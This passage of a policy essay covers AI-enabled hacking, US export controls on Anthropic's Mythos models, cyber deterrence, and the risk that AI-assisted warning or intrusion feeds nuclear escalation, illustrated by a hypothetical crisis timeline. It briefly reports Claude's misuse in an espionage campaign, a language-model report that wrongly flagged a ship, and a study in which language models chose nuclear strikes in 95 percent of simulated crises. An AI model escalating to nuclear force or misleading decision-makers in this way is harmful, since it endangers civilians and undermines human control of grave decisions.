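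Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders can't read them, is the classic American example of restricting software. In the mid-1990s, US law treated most encryption software as a military item. A company needed the State Department's specific approval to export it, and in a 1996 report, the National Academies called the process potentially "time-consuming and cumbersome." Many companies instead sold deliberately weakened versions abroad. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak keys, which left their visitors open to attack.

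This history supports Sherman, although the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products for some years, which an intelligence agency might count as a success. They did not stop it permanently, and the weak keys harmed people long after the policy ended.

The second case is closer to AI hacking. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty countries on exports of arms and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software." Security researchers feared that the wording would also cover the tools and information they exchange to repair flaws. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and won exemptions for defensive work. The drafters faced the same problem as Anthropic did in 2026, because a description of what an attack tool does also describes much of what a defender needs.

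Unlike users of 1990s encryption software, users of Fable and Mythos never receive a copy. The models stay on the company's servers, and customers send them requests. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* suggests that this may make access even harder to control than access to software. The June shutdown is partial evidence to the contrary. Nobody could have recalled every copy of an encryption program in an evening. Anthropic switched off both models at once, but it couldn't switch them off only for foreigners.

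Sherman's claim is therefore stronger when applied to the ability to find flaws than to any particular model. The government can shut down an American service, but it can't stop developers abroad from building another. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the June restriction was hard to sustain for this reason.

The legal basis was also shaky. Tech Policy Press's *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent by blocking Mythos* explains that courts and regulators have long accepted that export law can cover software. Applying the law to remote use was new. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Commerce had consistently held that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One of the rules that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including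 Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls this odd and adds that officials didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Critics of the ban proposed several alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, argue that the United States can't stop frontier AI from spreading but can regulate it better at home. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from upgrading vulnerable systems. Upgrading is the more practical proposal for a small utility, because it protects the utility whichever country's model the attacker uses. But upgrades are slow and expensive, and a temporary restriction could still help if defenders used the time to patch.

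### Whether AI favors attackers

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that AI helps defenders more than intruders because it is more useful for detection than for deception. Intruders have to deceive defenders by passing for a legitimate user or program, often for months, and one mistake can expose them. Defenders have to notice something odd in a huge volume of network activity, and AI has long been good at finding patterns in large amounts of data.

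The 2025 espionage campaign fits his argument fairly well, since Claude made mistakes and Anthropic noticed the hackers. It is less clear whether the disguised AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers fit. AI aided the deception, but US agencies found the scripts before reporting any disruption.

The PHP example is a bigger problem for Maschmeyer's argument, because an attacker who can take over a web server within minutes of a flaw becoming known may not need to stay hidden for long. Detection also helps only if someone acts on the alarm, and many small organizations have nobody on duty.

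Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed arguments on both sides in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). This approach has held up better than a single verdict because AI changes several things at once. It can help programmers write safer code, but it also lets them produce far more code, which creates more room for flaws. It can help a company respond faster to an intrusion, but it can also help one criminal attack many companies. Gains for defenders in one area don't offset losses in another if they fall on different organizations. Google, for example, can use a model to find flaws across its software, while a town with an old server may only face more attacks.

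CEPA, a Washington think tank, called the export ban irrelevant and the added risk from Mythos overstated, since much commercial software already had exploitable flaws. In September, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson 2026) reported that experts thought familiar security measures could largely control the threat. Some specialists called the following month "Black October." *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026) describes an unusual number of serious flaws and incidents, with AI playing a significant role in many of them. CEPA was right that the flaws already existed, but they become much more dangerous when several teams can find them in a week.

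The best evidence on actual attacks comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

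This finding supports the remedy that Johnson's experts recommend. It weakens any claim that AI already favors defenders overall, because attacks rose sharply even though defenders had the same models or better ones. It also weakens the case for restricting access by nationality, since people can get around such a rule with cheap open models or resold accounts.

Even attacks that are "not novel" put more organizations at risk when they are cheap and persistent. Organizations that neglected their security used to be safe some of the time because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. The agency could also count only attacks that someone had noticed, so it may have missed new methods, which are more likely than old ones to escape notice.

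## Deterrence and the risk that a cyberattack leads to nuclear war

Hackers keep launching cheap attacks partly because they seldom expect anyone to punish them. Governments are far more careful with nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. Outside authors have described how cyberattacks on the computers that detect missile launches and carry orders to nuclear forces could lead to nuclear war. That route is more plausible than the one the Bulletin's board feared in 2019, which was the sabotage of power and financial networks.

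### Why threats work differently in cyberspace

Nuclear threats are fairly easy to understand. Missile silos are hard to hide. The Stimson Center's *Deterrence and Accountability* points out that a nuclear-armed state wants its adversaries to know, or at least fear, what its weapons can do. Satellites and radar usually show where a missile was launched.

A hacker can work through hijacked computers in several countries or leave clues that point to somebody else. Investigators often identify the culprit eventually, as they did with Volt Typhoon, but a threat to retaliate months later is weaker than a threat to retaliate at once. A government that accuses the wrong country may also start a second conflict. *The Lawful Losers*, which examines American, British and German policy, lists both this political risk and the technical difficulty of tracing an attack among the main obstacles to deterrence.

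The need for secrecy also makes cyberattacks hard to use as a deterrent. A state can show off a missile without losing it, but it usually can't reveal hidden access to a network without losing that access. If a government warns a rival that it can black out a city through a particular maintenance login, the rival will close the login. If the government withholds the details, the warning may sound like a bluff. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) calls this the "cyber commitment problem."

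Most cyber operations are also too small to justify a military response. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines 48 traits of cyber conflict collected by other scholars. According to the list, cyber conflict is difficult to deter, and it escalates within cyberspace but has not yet escalated beyond it. These traits are probably connected, because attackers can often tolerate a response mild enough to avoid a war.

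Deterrence seems to work against some cyberattacks. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, observes that great powers have struggled to deter hacking in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks in specific situations. Lindsay adds that nuclear threats can limit how severe cyberattacks become. GovAI similarly judges that the threat of retaliation seems to keep the most capable states from causing a huge blackout in peacetime.

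### What AI might change

A government has to know who carried out a cyberattack before it can punish them. AI could help investigators compare an intrusion with thousands of earlier ones, but it also makes the skill of an attack a less useful clue to who was behind it. Skilled work used to suggest a government or a large criminal group, but an amateur with an AI agent can now do some of it.

AI might ease the commitment problem. If AI helps a state find new ways into a rival's networks easily, the state can reveal one as a demonstration and keep the rest secret. However, the rival can also use AI to search for the others.

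Lonergan argues that AI's speed could make threats of punishment more credible, because the target would have less chance of blocking the attack. But speed and autonomy also weaken the reassurance that deterrence needs. A country has little reason to back down if it thinks an AI agent will attack it anyway, or that nobody could stop the agent in time.

Denial doesn't require a defender to know who is attacking. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin 2026) reports the US National Academies' view that AI raises the danger for now but can strengthen security in the long run if ordinary security standards rise across society. Better protection may still do little to discourage attackers. One trait on Lohn's list is that successful defense does not deter them, and AI further reduces what they lose when an attempt fails. Denial is therefore valuable mainly because it limits the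 damage.

### A crisis, step by step

Imagine two nuclear-armed countries, Northland and Southland, in a standoff over an island. Northland sends orders to both its ordinary warships and its nuclear submarines over one communications network. Its defenders find an intruder in the network and suspect Southland.

The intruder may only want to know where the warships are. But the access needed to copy messages may also be enough to block them, so the defenders can't tell from the break-in alone whether the intruder plans to spy or to sabotage. Southland would have to admit to spying to reassure Northland, which would have little reason to believe that spying was all Southland intended.

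| Time | What happens | How AI could shorten the time or mislead | How people could stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Northland finds the intruder | An AI tool reports an attack before anyone has checked | Technicians confirm the finding by hand |
| Hour 2 | Analysts try to work out the intruder's purpose | A summary presents a guess as a firm conclusion | Analysts read the original records and argue the case for spying |
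| Hour 4 | Some messages to submarines fail, perhaps because Northland's own technicians have disconnected equipment | A model links unrelated faults into one apparent attack | Commanders use a backup channel and wait |
| Hour 5 | Commanders ask to put nuclear forces on alert | AI produces military options faster than leaders can question them | The leader refuses, or first calls Southland |
| Hour 6 | Southland detects the alert and prepares its own forces | AI correctly reports the preparations but not the reason for them | Both leaders agree to stand down |

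A tool that is usually right could still mislead Northland at hour 2. Suppose that out of 1,000 intrusions, 50 are preparations for attack and 950 are spying. An AI tool correctly flags 90 percent of the preparations, which is 45 cases, but also flags 10 percent of the spying, which is 95 cases:

45 ÷ (45 + 95) = 32 percent

About two-thirds of the tool's warnings would be false. These numbers are invented, and preparation for an attack would be more likely in a real standoff than in peacetime. But a leader who hears that the tool is "90 percent accurate" may think the chance of an attack is 90 percent.

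AI could also give governments more time to respond. It might detect an intruder a week before a standoff, while tensions are still low. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information.

Lindsay describes a second danger, in which the risk of war comes from a successful secret attack rather than a mistake. Better analysis in Northland may not remove this danger. Suppose Southland has secretly disabled 60 of Northland's 100 missiles. Southland can't reveal this without prompting repairs, so Northland still believes it has 100 working missiles. Each side thinks it is in a strong position and refuses to back down.

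American policy has made such an intrusion more dangerous. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to significant non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. The Deep Cuts Commission, an arms control group, reads this as suggesting that a cyberattack could qualify, and notes that Russia has adopted similar language. The Arms Control Association's *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?* reports that the United States has made extensive efforts to get into the nuclear command systems of Russia, China and North Korea. Each government may see the other side's intrusions as a possible first step to war, even if it regards its own as prudent.

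No known cyber operation has led to a crisis like this, and Lindsay stresses how hard it is to secretly take control of nuclear command systems remotely. But officials have begun to rehearse the early stages. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress responded to a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan, during which US intelligence detected preparations for cyberattacks. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented operations played Beijing.

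### How the Bulletin's authors see the danger

In *Cyberattacks on Russia*, Ramana and Kurando (2019) make the most direct case that hacking could contribute to nuclear war. Their article, written for the Bulletin's magazine, is about cyberattacks, not AI. They argue that attacks could endanger Russia's nuclear command system because it relies heavily on computers and communications. Russia also keeps missiles ready to launch within tens of seconds, and the United States keeps hundreds of weapons at similar readiness, so there could be very little time to discover that a warning was false.

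The article opens with Vladimir Putin's statement that Russia had neutralized almost 25 million "cyberattacks and other criminal attempts" around the 2018 World Cup. This figure adds little to the argument because it comes from Putin and covers Russia's information infrastructure in general, so it doesn't show how many attackers got near a nuclear system. The point about launch times is stronger because it applies even if serious intrusions are rare.

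In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) worry more about human judgment. Slovic studies the psychology of risk, and Lin is the former board member who wrote about information warfare in 2019. They argue that, even without a cyber operation, AI can give leaders reports faster than they can absorb them, and that even accurate reports can mislead without context. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that missile launchers are moving, and a worried official has to guess why.

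Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and could choose a nuclear strike on a city to end it sooner. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent among those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this "psychic numbing," meaning that people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

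When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent. But total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 percent, mostly for the one that would kill 100,000, which now looked moderate by comparison. An AI system that drafts a leader's options could therefore affect the decision by including some options and omitting others, even if every number is correct.

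The experiment tested neither AI nor leaders in a real crisis, so it supports the claim about numbing much better than the claim about AI. An incident in spring 2026 is more relevant to the claim about AI. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) recounts a CNN report that a US military analyst had used a language model to write an intelligence report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept it. The title is accurate only if China would have answered an interception with force. Still, an AI error led to military preparations without any hacker's involvement.

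Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak are more optimistic. In their 2025 Bulletin article, they consider six ways AI could cause a major war and conclude that it probably won't. Their question is broader than whether an intruder in a nuclear network could set off such a war. Burdette's later work with colleagues at RAND, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), mentions cyber operations more directly and recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for cyber resilience, a form of deterrence by denial.

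Slovic and Lin argue that today's AI can contribute to a nuclear war, while Burdette and his co-authors judge that a major war is unlikely to start because of AI. The two articles differ sharply in tone, but their conclusions are compatible. A one percent chance of AI leading to such a war would fit both claims, and many people would find that risk unacceptable.

Researchers disagree more clearly about what needs fixing. Better security and verification should help a great deal if the main problem is hacked or faulty warning systems, but less if it is how people react under pressure, because a leader can make a terrible decision based on accurate information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) takes a position close to Slovic and Lin's. It cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated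 crises, but considers human misperception a more realistic danger than a machine that launches missiles.

### Whether AI could give cyberattacks strategic effect

History supports the more skeptical view. Cyberattacks played a relatively modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points to the months of planning and thousands of hours of labor that sophisticated attacks require.

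*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer 2026), a RAND paper rather than a Bulletin essay, argues that AI will loosen this limit. Sulmeyer writes that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects on a conflict because attackers couldn't predict the results with confidence, complex secrecy rules got in their way, and they lacked enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts, which he considers the most important limit.

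There is good evidence that this limit is weakening. In an earlier RAND study, AI assistance gave people no statistically significant advantage in hacking tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made these abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Just Security reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, leading models went from near zero on expert-level challenges in mid-2025 to 60 percent by late fall.

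These results make part of the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) outdated. The report summarizes a July 2025 roundtable where experts described attackers' use of AI as incremental. But they also warned that even brief periods of autonomy could speed up operations and make them harder to attribute, which is more relevant to a crisis.

The difficulty of predicting results may be harder to overcome. A general who plans an air raid for 3 a.m. needs the enemy's radar to fail at that time, and a model that solves 60 percent of hacking challenges can't guarantee that it will. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-enabled attacks could rival physical ones by outpacing recovery. An attacker who can strike again after every repair doesn't need to predict each result so precisely, but an attack across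 a whole country would still face the coordination problem GovAI identified.

Even if Sulmeyer is right about the damage, AI may not make war more likely, because cyberattacks could become much more useful in wars that begin for other reasons. But cyber conflict may have stayed in cyberspace partly because it did so little harm, and governments might show less restraint after a much more harmful attack.

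### Treaties and other remedies

A ban on cyberattacks would be very hard to enforce, because inspectors can't count hidden logins the way they count missiles. Lindsay considers cyber arms control inherently not credible, because cyber operations rely on deception and a treaty would ask governments to promise not to deceive. States have preferred looser arrangements. Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024), in *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, find that states have not embraced formal multilateral cooperation, despite increasingly sophisticated attacks.

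"The false promise of cyber conventions," a 2023 Bulletin essay by two technology security specialists, is about diplomacy rather than AI. According to a newsletter summary (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023), it argues that Russia, China and their allies are trying to undermine existing norms, and that the United States and Europe must refocus and strengthen their cyber diplomacy in response. Norms can help countries agree on whom to condemn or sanction, even if they don't stop a determined attacker.

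A narrower promise to stay out of nuclear command systems would serve both sides' interests better, since neither wants the other to lose control of its weapons. Ramana and Kurando go further and call for an end to cyberattacks generally, especially on military systems. Both promises are hard to verify, and a state that expects war has a strong incentive to cheat. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) presents proposals from a dialogue between nongovernmental American and Russian experts. It also covers the "fail-safe" review of American nuclear systems, which US law requires and which doesn't depend on Russian cooperation.

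Ramana and Kurando's other proposal, to stop keeping missiles ready for launch at short notice, seems more promising. The Deep Cuts Commission also lists changes to launch policy among the steps a country can take alone. More time before launch would help whether the false warning came from a hacker, a faulty sensor or an AI model. The main objection is that an enemy might destroy missiles that take longer to launch before anyone could use them. This matters less for a country whose submarines would survive a first strike, if it can still communicate with them.

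Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending this agreement to all nuclear-armed states. In the Northland crisis, such a promise would leave the final decision to a person, but it would not necessarily cover the AI tools used to warn that person that an attack had begun.
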